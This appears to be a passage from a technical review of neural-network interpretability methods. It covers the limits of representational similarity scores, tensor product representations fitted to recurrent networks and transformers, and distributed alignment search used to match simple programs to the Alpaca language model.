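$R$ can be any matrix with orthonormal columns, so individual neurons can still look arbitrary. But the inner product of two hidden vectors is $x_i^{\top}VSV^{\top}x_j$, which does not depend on $R$, so the training data determine the whole table of inner products. The data also determine the table for minimum-representation-norm networks, but the two tables differ unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Braun and colleagues call the representations in both kinds of network task-specific, and those in general and least-squares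 networks task-agnostic.

### A random walk among equivalent networks

To see how this affects similarity scores, Braun and colleagues took networks of each type except the general one and changed their weights in small random steps that preserved both the type and the function. The outputs stayed the same, but the hidden activations drifted, and a linear decoder fitted to them at the start soon failed.

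They then compared hidden layers from separate walks, some with the same function and some with different ones. Sharing a function raised the regression score only slightly, while the type of solution mattered far more. Least-squares networks best predicted other networks' hidden layers, even across different functions, because their own hidden layers also carry information irrelevant to the task. The lowest scores came from predicting a task-agnostic layer from a task-specific layer in a network that computed the same function. A researcher who relied on regression alone could easily judge networks with different functions to be more alike than networks with the same function.

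RSA did better when comparing two task-specific networks, where the correlation stayed constant during the walk. Whenever a least-squares network was involved, the correlation varied unpredictably, whether or not the functions matched. Even among task-specific networks, a minimum-weight-norm network and a minimum-representation-norm network with the same function did not match perfectly. RSA therefore reliably indicates function when both networks belong to the same task-specific type. Someone comparing a known model with an opaque one would first need to know the opaque network's type, which activations alone don't reveal.

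Robustness to noise in the weights is a reason to expect task-specific networks. In the tiny network, an error in $b$ changes the output in proportion to the hidden activation, and a large $b$ magnifies errors in $a$. With the noise suitably scaled, only minimum-representation-norm networks minimise the expected damage. Good generalisation is not a reason, since Braun and colleagues prove that networks with task-agnostic hidden layers can also reach the lowest possible error on a second dataset. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't favour task-specific networks either, because it depends only on the size of the overall map.

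Training may also favour such networks, since gradient descent tends towards solutions with small norms. This is the best reason to think similarity scores are more informative in practice than in the worst case. The equations cover every solution, however a network might reach it, so they don't show which solutions training favours.

### From linear to nonlinear networks

Nobody has a full list of solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues tested the main result on them by experiment. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label. They also tried changes that leave the output exactly the same, such as adding neurons with no outgoing weights or splitting a neuron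 into two half-strength copies. These changes alone could destroy the task structure in the table of similarities. Adding noise to the weights then harmed most of the altered networks more than the originals, in line with the linear theory.

The separation of function and representation therefore holds in a nonlinear network, where the researchers checked it by intervention. But they had to use an optimiser to find the elephants, so we can learn little from the experiment about the networks that ordinary training produces.

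Scores can be lopsided even when nobody has altered the network. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two yes-or-no features of a string of bits, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network generalised perfectly on both, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

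As a result, this network was very similar under RSA to networks trained only on the easy question and very different from those trained only on the hard one. If the known model computed only the easy feature, its RSA score with the opaque network would be high even though it lacked half of what that network computes. In a related comparison, networks trained on several hard questions resembled networks trained on easy questions more than they resembled one another.

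Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance to two main causes. First, networks learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a nonlinear feature can have several representations that no linear map connects. Their example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. XOR is simple enough to write out by hand as two networks, each with two hidden neurons that are either on or off.

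| Input bits | Network 1: "at least one" and "both" | Network 2: "only the first" and "only the second" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first network subtracts its second neuron from its first, and the second network adds its two neurons. Both compute XOR correctly on every input. But RSA between their hidden layers is −0.79, and regressing either layer on the other scores only 0.33. No matrix $G$ could turn one layer into the other, because each layer represents two inputs identically that the other represents differently. The two networks compute different intermediate values, so in the strict sense they run different algorithms, and the low RSA score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence about the function.

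### When the inputs decide the score

The choice of test inputs can produce a high similarity score between systems that have little in common. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two systems built from known formulas. The similarity of two hidden vectors depended on the distance between the stimuli in one system and on the angle between them, as seen from the origin, in the other.

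On a made-up dataset of birds and bicycles, distances and angles varied together, so the two tables of similarities were highly correlated. On one of dogs and airplanes, the same two systems had a low correlation. Two clusters in different directions from the origin differ in both distance and angle, but if one lies directly behind the other, they differ only in distance. Dujmović and colleagues call the spurious match a mimic effect and the dependence on the dataset a modulation effect. They argue that both are plausible in real studies, because the categories in common image datasets are arranged in hierarchies that can determine the scores.

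Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, report the opposite problem, in which networks that perform the same task equally well get low similarity scores. The changes they consider are far more restricted than applying an arbitrary matrix $G$ to the hidden layer, which one might doubt any real network would do. They start from a stimulus with a symmetry, such as a direction on a circle, where no direction is special.

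Suppose four neurons encode the direction, with preferred directions 90° apart. Each responds with the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus, or with 0 when the cosine is negative. The test stimuli point to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If the neurons prefer those same directions, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the responses to any two different stimuli have an inner product of 0. If we rotate all four preferences by 45°, each stimulus activates two neurons at 0.71 each, and the responses to neighbouring stimuli have an inner product of 0.5. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a rotation never affects performance when the task, the readout and the error measure all respect the symmetry.

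Adding neurons reduces the problem. With eight neurons of the same width, the similarity of two neighbouring stimuli varies by at most about 0.10, compared with 0.5 for four neurons. Narrower neurons make it worse again. Training can too, as in one simulation where the preferences of 15 neurons collapsed onto four directions.

The effect also appeared in 1,000 autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) trained on rotated copies of a single handwritten character. The further apart two networks' preferences were, the lower their CKA, with a correlation of −0.91. A network's preferences had no clear relation to how well it reproduced the images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't always regard CKA's sensitivity to these preferences as a flaw, since a researcher may want to know how the neurons divide up the circle. But it is a problem for anyone who reads a low score as a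 difference in function.

### Telling algorithms apart by what a network learns next

The speed of further learning might distinguish two algorithms when neither outputs nor activations do. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, trained 100 small ReLU networks to compute $2x+2$. A network could double the input and then add 2, or add 1 and then double. If it doubles first, changing one step gives $4x+2$, while $4x+4$ takes two changes. If it adds first, only $4x+4$ of these two mappings can be reached by changing one step, since $4(x+1)=4x+4$.

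They fine-tuned each network on six such pairs of new mappings and recorded which mapping in each pair it learned faster. If at least five of the six pairs favored the same algorithm, they assigned the network that algorithm. This classified 13 networks as doubling first and 54 as adding first, and left 33 unclassified. If the results were random, about 22 of the 100 networks would be classified.

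None of the usual comparisons revealed the split. RSA and CKA scores were no higher within the groups than between them. Linear decoders recovered both $x+1$ and $2x$ from every hidden layer of every network, as expected, since each is a linear function of the input. In two further experiments on images of shapes, learning speed again divided the networks into groups that similarity scores did not distinguish.

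But these groups may not correspond to algorithms. Coin flips are a weak baseline, since all six pairs have the same form and a network that favours one mapping for any reason will probably favour similar ones. The larger group also has a simpler explanation. The mapping $4x+4$ is exactly twice $2x+2$, so any of the networks could reach it by doubling its last layer, whatever the earlier layers do.

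Morrison and colleagues give their own counterexample. They built a network by hand that plainly doubles first, and the method classified it correctly under ordinary gradient descent. When they added a penalty that pulled the weights towards one another, the method classified the same network as adding first. They conclude that either the method was wrong about this network or a network's algorithm depends partly on how it learns. If it does, nobody could read the algorithm off a frozen network.

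Spare capacity can also affect learning speed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks that learned modular addition and then subtraction. A network that concentrated its computation in fewer neurons needed 652 rounds of training to learn subtraction, while one that spread it out needed 1,480. When the first network's nearly unused neurons were removed, it could still add as well as before, but it needed 1,204 rounds to learn subtraction. These nearly unused neurons therefore accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the two networks.

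### What similarity scores can recover

Most of the failures so far come from examples that researchers designed to produce them. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on ordinary trained networks, using 35 image models trained on the same dataset. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method, then measured the gap between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between them, in units of their typical spread. The gap was 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA and 2.09 for linear regression. Combining several measures raised it to 12.42. The ranking was similar for brain scans, where the task was to match the same visual region across different people.

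These results are strong and favour the stricter measures over regression, but they concern families rather than algorithms. A strict measure may do well here because it picks up implementation details that two networks with the same algorithm need not share.

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing mechanism. They trained groups of networks on data with artificial cues that revealed the correct label to different degrees, so that the groups came to rely on different features. RSA and CKA both separated the groups perfectly for an image classifier, scoring 1.00, but scored only 0.47 and 0.38 for the language model BERT. They also tested whether networks with more similar hidden layers gave more similar outputs. For the image classifier, the correlation was 0.12 with RSA and 0.30 with CKA. None of the 24 measures was consistently best across the benchmark's six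 tests. CKA ranked first for language models but eleventh for networks that process graphs.

Morrison and colleagues point out that even a perfect grouping would not reveal which group runs which algorithm. A known model can help, because researchers can compute the distances it predicts and check which candidate is closest to the opaque network. They can test this procedure in advance by generating data from each candidate and seeing whether the procedure identifies the right one. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) calls such simulations the gold standard. In its own simulations, which use judgements about triplets of items, the procedure identified the right model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets.

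Better stimuli may help more than additional data. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024) urge researchers to manipulate images based on a theory instead of relying on whatever a dataset contains. In the earlier example, a researcher who suspected that one system used distances and the other angles would test both on dogs and airplanes, where the two hypotheses predict different tables.

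This works only if each hypothesis predicts a particular table. The hypothesis that the network is a least-squares solution does not predict one, because such networks can have almost any hidden distances.

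## Tensor products as a formula for recurrent encodings

A formula for a network's hidden vectors makes a more specific prediction than a table of distances, because it gives a vector that researchers can put into the network to see what happens. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed one such formula, the tensor product representation, as a way for neural networks to represent symbolic structures such as sequences. Researchers fit this formula to the opaque network's vectors, so the fully understood model is an equation. The formula describes only what the network stores, not how the network computes it.

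### Binding symbols to positions

The formula treats a sequence as a set of pairs. Each pair consists of a filler, which is a symbol, and a role, which is usually the symbol's position. Every filler and every role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, the formula takes their outer product, a table of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. It then adds up the tables for all the pairs:

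$$T=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i=\sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}.$$

Suppose the symbols A and B have the vectors $f_A=(1,2)$ and $f_B=(3,1)$, and the first and second positions have the vectors $r_1=(1,0)$ and $r_2=(1,1)$. The sequence AB then has the encoding

$$f_Ar_1^{\top}+f_Br_2^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sequence BA has a different encoding, with rows (4, 1) and (3, 2). If both positions had the same role vector, the two encodings would be identical and the order would be lost.

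Multiplying the table by $u_1=(1,-1)$, which has inner product 1 with $r_1$ and 0 with $r_2$, recovers the first symbol of AB. The result is (1, 2), the vector for A. Such a $u$ exists for every position if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

Replacing a symbol is just as easy. Subtracting $f_Ar_1^{\top}$ from the table for AB and adding $f_Br_1^{\top}$ gives a table with rows (6, 3) and (2, 1), which is the encoding of BB.

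A real hidden layer doesn't have to look like this table, so researchers flatten the table $T$ into a list of numbers, $\mathrm{vec}(T)$, and fit a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$ to bring $W\,\mathrm{vec}(T)+b$ as close as possible to the network's vector.

### Replacing the encoder with the formula

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) tested the formula on recurrent networks with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a hidden vector at each step. The decoder receives only the final vector, here 60 numbers long, and must produce the whole output from it. The networks learned to copy sequences of up to six digits.

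McCoy and colleagues froze each trained network, collected its encodings, and fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors and the final linear map to those encodings. They had to choose the roles in advance and tried six role schemes.

To judge the fit, they devised a substitution test. They removed the encoder, gave the formula's vector to the original decoder without further training, and counted how many sequences it output correctly. A vector can be numerically close to the real one and still lead to the wrong output, so the test measures whether the formula captures the information the decoder needs. The test resembles model stitching, but they did not train the connecting map to make the decoder's output correct.

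They ran the same test on networks that had learned to reverse the digits, to sort them, or to interleave them by taking digits alternately from the left and right ends. The table gives the substitution accuracies, averaged over five networks for each task.

| Role scheme | Roles for the sequence 3, 1, 1, 6 | Copy | Reverse | Interleave | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
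| Right to left | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Both directions | (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Neighbouring digits | start and 1, 3 and 1, 1 and 6, 1 and end | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Place in a tree (L = left, R = right) | L, RLL, RLR, RR | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Bag of words | the same role for all four | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

The roles depend on the task. Copying favours positions counted from the left, and reversal favours positions counted from the right. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and the bag of words, which discards order, does about as well as any other role scheme.

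The two-directional scheme may owe some of its success to the flexibility of having more roles, since it needs 21 for sequences of up to six digits and the left-to-right scheme needs only six. However, having many roles is not enough, because the neighbour scheme has more than 100 and still fails at copying.

The formula can also fail the test. When the encoder and decoder were both bidirectional, no role scheme scored above 0.18 on copying, although the network copied 83% of sequences correctly. McCoy and colleagues suggest that such networks may use roles nobody tried, or may not use tensor products. When the encoder and decoder were both tree-shaped, tree roles scored 0.96 and every other scheme scored below 0.10.

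### How much a good fit shows

A good fit shows less than the term "tensor product" suggests. McCoy and colleagues gave fillers and roles 20 dimensions each, enough for the ten digits and the six left-to-right positions to have linearly independent vectors. All 60 products of a digit and a position can then be linearly independent too, and the final linear map can send each of them to any vector. The formula is therefore equivalent to a lookup table with one vector for every digit in every position.

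A good fit therefore shows that the encoding is a sum in which a 3 in second place contributes the same vector whatever the other digits are. This is a substantial finding about a nonlinear network, but it doesn't show that this vector has anything in common with the one for a 3 in fifth place.

Shortening the filler vectors helps test this, because the formula can then no longer give every digit-position pair an arbitrary vector. In a network trained to reverse sequences, substitution accuracy was 0.82 with three dimensions for the ten digits and 0.04 with two. The digits therefore seem to have related arrangements in every position. The roles were harder to compress, with accuracy at 0.67 when the six positions had five dimensions and 0.37 when they had four.

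### Weaker structure in sentence encoders

McCoy and colleagues also fitted the formula to four existing sentence encoders, using words as fillers. To test a fit, they trained a classifier on an encoder's real vectors and then ran it on the formula's vectors. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

On this task, the classifier for the encoder InferSent was 84% accurate with the real vectors, 72% with the best role scheme and 66% with a bag of words. Structure mattered more for SPINN, an encoder that combines words along a parse tree. Its classifier was 79% accurate with the real vectors, 69% with tree roles and 54% with a bag of words. For the encoder Skip-thought, no scheme did better than 35%, close to chance with three possible answers. On three other tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, the bag of words did about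 as well as the structured schemes.

The encoders keep some information about word order. Under left-to-right roles, subtracting the encoding of "I see" from that of "I see now" should give the same vector as subtracting the encoding of "you know" from that of "you know now". Under right-to-left roles the two results should differ, because the extra word changes the role of every word before it. McCoy and colleagues built sets of such equations to test for each scheme. All four encoders did worst on the equations that test for a bag of words, which ignores order.

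McCoy and colleagues conjecture that these encodings are a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure. The digit experiments suggest that this could happen because training does little to make an encoder preserve word order when the task rarely depends on it, as with sorting.

### Learning the roles and editing the encoding

The formula works only if someone first guesses the right roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to find them. Their opaque model was a recurrent network with 100 hidden neurons that turned commands into actions, a task called SCAN. For example, "jump opposite left" means turn left twice and then jump. The recurrent network got 98.47% of new commands right.

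None of the six hand-written role schemes exceeded 44% substitution accuracy on this network. The role-learning network reads a command and gives each word a weighted mixture of 50 role vectors, with a penalty that pushes it towards one role per word. It reached 94.83% substitution accuracy. When Soulos and colleagues forced each word to have exactly one role and refitted the formula, accuracy was 92.44%.

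The learned roles are complicated but interpretable. The role-learning network used only 16 of the 50 available roles, and Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 rules that predict every role correctly for 98.7% of the 20,910 commands. One role is assigned only to the word "and". Another occurs only in commands that contain "after", where the network has to carry out the second part first.

Soulos and colleagues then changed individual words in the opaque network's encoding of a command. They subtracted one filler-role product from the encoder's output vector, added another and passed the result to the decoder. The new value came from the formula, whereas an interchange intervention would copy it from a run on another input.

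One example was the command "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice". Replacing "run" with "look" in the command's vector changed the end of the output from turning left and running, twice, to turning left and looking, twice. They made four more changes to the same vector, replacing "jump" with "walk", "left" with "right", "twice" with "thrice" and "opposite" with "around". The decoder gave the correct output each time. If a new word would have changed the roles of other words, they updated those roles too.

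Soulos and colleagues report that the output changed as predicted with high accuracy, even after a long series of edits. The standard deviation across three runs was below one percentage point for every number of edits.

These edits are stronger evidence than the substitution test. Substitution discards whatever part of the encoding the formula misses, whereas an edit leaves it in place. If that part held a second copy of the word "run", the decoder would receive conflicting information after the edit and might still output running. Each edit also tests one word, and errors can build up over a series of edits.

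The two kinds of evidence are not independent, though. If the formula reproduces the encodings of two commands almost exactly, it also gives nearly the right difference between them, so adding that difference to the first encoding moves it close to the second. The edits add evidence that the part of the encodings the formula misses doesn't interfere.

Together, the tests are evidence that the decoder uses the word-role pairs in the formula, but they don't show that the network runs a particular algorithm. Soulos and colleagues say they don't know how the encoder's weights turn a command into this sum, and the formula doesn't describe how the decoder turns the sum into actions.

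### When a simplified model stops matching

All of these tests use inputs similar to the ones researchers used to fit the formula, so the formula might still differ from the network on other inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) checked for this problem by simplifying parts of transformers and comparing each simplified version with its original on new kinds of input.

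They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a nesting depth of up to ten. The task was to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its partner. The transformers were perfect on familiar bracket patterns, nearly perfect on new patterns and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting. The transformers' mechanism resembled a hand-written algorithm for this task, in which the first attention layer works out the depth at each position and the second uses it to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

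Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer, where attention depends on how well vectors called queries match vectors called keys. In one version, they kept only the few directions along which these vectors varied most on training data, and in another, they replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster. They also tried one-hot attention, which puts all the attention on the best-matching bracket and doesn't depend on any data.

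Four directions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. Even with eight directions, it did poorly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled well. One-hot attention matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore make a network seem to generalise worse or better than it does.

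The simplified vectors seem to keep coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones. The finer features may matter even though they account for little of the variance, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network.

The problem also appeared in four-layer transformers that learned to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that probably performs induction reduced agreement with the original model on such names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and that they simplified only one component at a time.

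The tensor product formula could also overestimate the network, as one-hot attention did. In the SCAN experiment, the rules for the roles worked equally well on training and test commands, but both were drawn from the same set. Recurrent networks are known to fail badly on some unfamiliar combinations in SCAN. The formula can bind any word to any role, so it might give a correct encoding for a combination that the real encoder gets wrong.

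Researchers can also fit a simplified model to altered inputs. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) did this with restaurant reviews that differed in one respect, such as the opinion of the service. But the method only helps with the kinds of change that appear in the training data.

### Tensor products in transformers

A recurrent encoder compresses a sequence into one vector, while a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) therefore used the vector at the full stop, which earlier work had found to capture the content of the preceding sentence. They fitted the formula to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with the roles subject, verb and object.

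The formula explained more than 60% of the variance in each of three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) and more than 90% in three sentence-embedding models. Since the sentences differed only in those three words, most of the remaining variance in the language models probably comes from combinations of words, which a sum over single words can't capture.

To test whether the language models use this structure, Zhang and McCoy gave them prompts like "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the right continuation is "linguist". They used the formula to predict how an activation would differ if the prompt had a different subject, instead of copying the activation from such a prompt. Across layers and token positions, the predicted activations had nearly the same effects as copied ones, with a correlation of at least 0.9998 in all three models.

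This confirms the predicted effect inside the opaque models, but it is weak evidence for tensor products specifically. Each swap changed only the subject, so a lookup table with one vector for each occupation could make the same predictions. In a smaller but more relevant experiment, Zhang and McCoy left some filler-role pairs out of the formula's training data, and the formula still approximated the encodings that contained them. A lookup table would have no entry for those pairs. This shows that the formula can handle combinations that are new to it, but not that it stays accurate when an input is unfamiliar to the language model.

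*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) compares the formula directly with a lookup table. It studies OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers already knew that a separate linear decoder for each square could read the board from OthelloGPT's activations. The decoders use 192 directions in total, one for each of three states (empty, current player's piece, opponent's piece) on each of 64 squares.

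Lee and colleagues trained a single decoder with squares as roles and the three states as fillers, using 52 dimensions for the squares and two for the states. It was 99% accurate, like the separate decoders, but had 57.5% as many parameters. They then changed a square's state in OthelloGPT's activations by swapping one outer product for another, and found almost no errors when they compared the model's predicted moves with those the rules would allow on the altered board.

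Adding a direction from the separate decoders worked about as well. Lee and colleagues also helped both methods by trying a range of edit strengths for every test position. The edits therefore show that OthelloGPT uses the state of the board to predict moves, but not that tensor products describe its encoding better than 192 unrelated directions do. With 64 dimensions for the 64 squares, the tensor product decoder almost exactly reproduced the separate directions, as expected of a formula with as much freedom as a lookup table. The evidence for shared structure is that 52 dimensions were enough and that the vectors for the squares, when plotted, reflected the rows and columns of the board.

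## A simple algorithm matched to the language model Alpaca

A program describes more than the tensor product formula does. It specifies which intermediate values to compute and how each affects the output, so it also predicts how overwriting one would affect the output. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used short programs as known models for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Stanford researchers made by training LLaMA to follow instructions. They tested the programs' predictions by intervening inside Alpaca.

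### Programs as causal graphs

To compare a program with a network, researchers write the program as a causal graph. Each variable is a node, with arrows from the variables it depends on and a rule for computing its value from theirs. A neural network is a causal graph too, with neurons as nodes and arithmetic as rules. Causal abstraction is the theory of when the small graph accurately simplifies the large one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition as

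$$\tau\big(\mathcal L_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big)=\mathcal H_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the network, $\mathcal H$ is the program, and $\tau$ translates the network's inputs, activations and interventions into the program's terms. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate first and then intervene on the program. The program abstracts the network if the two results match for every input and intervention. Researchers using IIA check this only for the outputs and a sample of swaps.

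Finding $\tau$ is the hard part. Earlier methods assumed that each variable has its own group of neurons, but this assumption can fail even in a network with two hidden neurons. Geiger and colleagues give an example of such a network, which computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its first layer rotates the input by 20° to produce the hidden values $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the network outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2-1.8$ is positive. The matching program stores the two inputs as $p$ and $q$ and returns "$p$ and $q$".

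The hidden neurons are (−0.34, 0.94) on the input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) on (1, 1). If we run the program on (0, 1) but take $p$ from the run on (1, 1), the answer becomes "true". Copying the network's first neuron in the same way gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". But the network does store $p$. Rotating the hidden vectors back by 20° turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 1). If we then copy the first coordinate and rotate forward again, we get the hidden vector for (1, 1), and the network answers "true".

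### Learning the rotation

In this example we know the rotation because we know the weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. If $h(b)$ is the hidden vector on the base input and $h(s_j)$ is the one on the source input for variable $j$, the intervention replaces $h(b)$ with

$$h'=R^{-1}\Big(P_0\,R\,h(b)+\sum_j P_j\,R\,h(s_j)\Big).$$

$R$ is an orthogonal matrix, so it can only rotate or reflect. $P_j$ keeps the coordinates assigned to variable $j$ and sets the others to zero, while $P_0$ keeps those that belong to no swapped variable. DAS rotates all the vectors, takes each swapped variable's coordinates from its source and the rest from the base, and rotates back.

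Training then looks for the $R$ that minimises

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal L_{h\leftarrow h'}(b),\ \mathcal H_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the program's answer. Both models stay frozen and only $R$ changes. Since the program supplies the answers that $R$ learns to produce, a high score on the training swaps may partly reflect the fitting.

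Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike. With 16 neurons per layer, rotating the first hidden layer gave an IIA of 0.97 when each pair's verdict was assigned two coordinates, and 1.00 when it was assigned eight. The best alignment without a rotation reached 0.73. A rival program that stores the first object itself scored about 0.5, which is chance. These scores are for training swaps, from the best of three runs.

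### Four programs for a price check

Wu and colleagues wanted a task with an intermediate step, but most of the tasks they tried were too hard for the public models of the time, so they settled on a price check. They prompted Alpaca to say yes only if an item costs between two bounds, such as 2.50 and 7.50 dollars, and then gave it an amount. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time when the bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart.

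The researchers wrote four programs that all solve the task perfectly, so their outputs are identical. But the programs imply different results when a stored value is copied from a source input to a base input. Suppose the base input asks whether 1.50 is between 2.50 and 7.50, and the source asks whether 9.50 is between 3.50 and 8.50. The answer to both is no. If Alpaca stores whether the amount is above the lower bound, copying that value from source to base should change the answer to yes, because 1.50 is already below the upper bound. If it stores the midpoint of the range, copying the source's midpoint should leave the answer at no, because 1.50 is 4.50 away from 6.00 and half the base range is only 2.50.

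| Program | Intermediate values | Predicted answer after the swap | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | Yes | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether it is below the upper bound | Yes, if only the first value changes | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | No | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
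| Bracket identity | The range itself | No | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

Wu and colleagues rejected the last two programs. The first two are compatible because the left-boundary program is a less detailed version of the other.

They ran the search in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, on the vectors for the tokens from the amount onwards. Each vector has 4,096 entries, so trying every possible number of coordinates for a variable would take too long. Their version of the method, Boundless DAS, learns this number along with the rotation. Variable $j$ gets the rotated coordinates between two trainable boundaries, $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$, and the $k$-th coordinate gets the weight

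$$(M_j)_k=\sigma\!\Big(\frac{k-b_j}{\beta}\Big)\,\sigma\!\Big(\frac{b_{j+1}-k}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight says how much of the coordinate comes from the source. With boundaries at 100 and 300 and $\beta=50$, coordinate 200 has a weight of 0.78 and coordinate 350, which is outside the boundaries, still has 0.27. These soft edges allow training to move the boundaries gradually. As $\beta$ falls from 50 to 0.1, the weights approach 1 and 0, and Wu and colleagues round them for the final test. In successful runs, a variable needed 5–10% of the coordinates, or roughly 200 to 400. In failed runs, the space between the boundaries shrank to nothing.

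One of the places where the two boundary programs fitted best was layer 10, a token or two after the amount. The scores then dropped for several tokens and rose again at the last token of the prompt, where Alpaca produces its answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes the boundary checks at the earlier token and later copies the results to the last one.

### Changed prompts and control tests

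The learned rotation has 16.8 million entries (4,096 × 4,096), and Wu and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples. All the scores in the table above come from separate test examples. Because these follow the same template as the training examples, Wu and colleagues reused the rotations on changed prompts without retraining them.

| Test prompts | Program | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
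| A range of 2.51 to 5.51, after training on 5.49 to 8.49 | Left boundary | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| An irrelevant sentence before the instruction | Left and right boundary | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "True" and "False" in place of "yes" and "no" | Left and right boundary | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The new price range is a good test because the rotation could have learned particular prices, which would not have helped there. Changing the answer words weakened the match mainly in the final layers at the last token, where one would expect Alpaca to turn its decision into a word.

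As a control, Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with a random one. At the token where the boundary checks seemed to finish, IIA fell from 0.83 to 0.53. They also trained a rotation for a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task. Its IIA reached 0.69, but always giving the most common answer would score 0.66. This random model could be pushed towards "dog" and "give" as easily as towards "yes" and "no". On the changed prompts, its IIA dropped to zero.

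IIA was still 0.71 when Wu and colleagues tested only examples that Alpaca had answered wrongly, which is harder to interpret. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these examples and narrowly misses the right answer. The left-boundary program's IIA of 0.90 is also higher than Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85, which they attribute to swaps that happen to put the model in a better state. Alternatively, the rotation may have learned part of the task itself.

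### What a high score supports

A high IIA means that researchers usually predicted correctly what would happen inside the opaque model. For Alpaca, this supports the claim that certain directions at certain tokens carry the results of the boundary checks, and that changing them changes the answer as the program predicts. This is much stronger evidence than a similarity score, but it doesn't show how Alpaca compares two prices, because the program does that in a single step.

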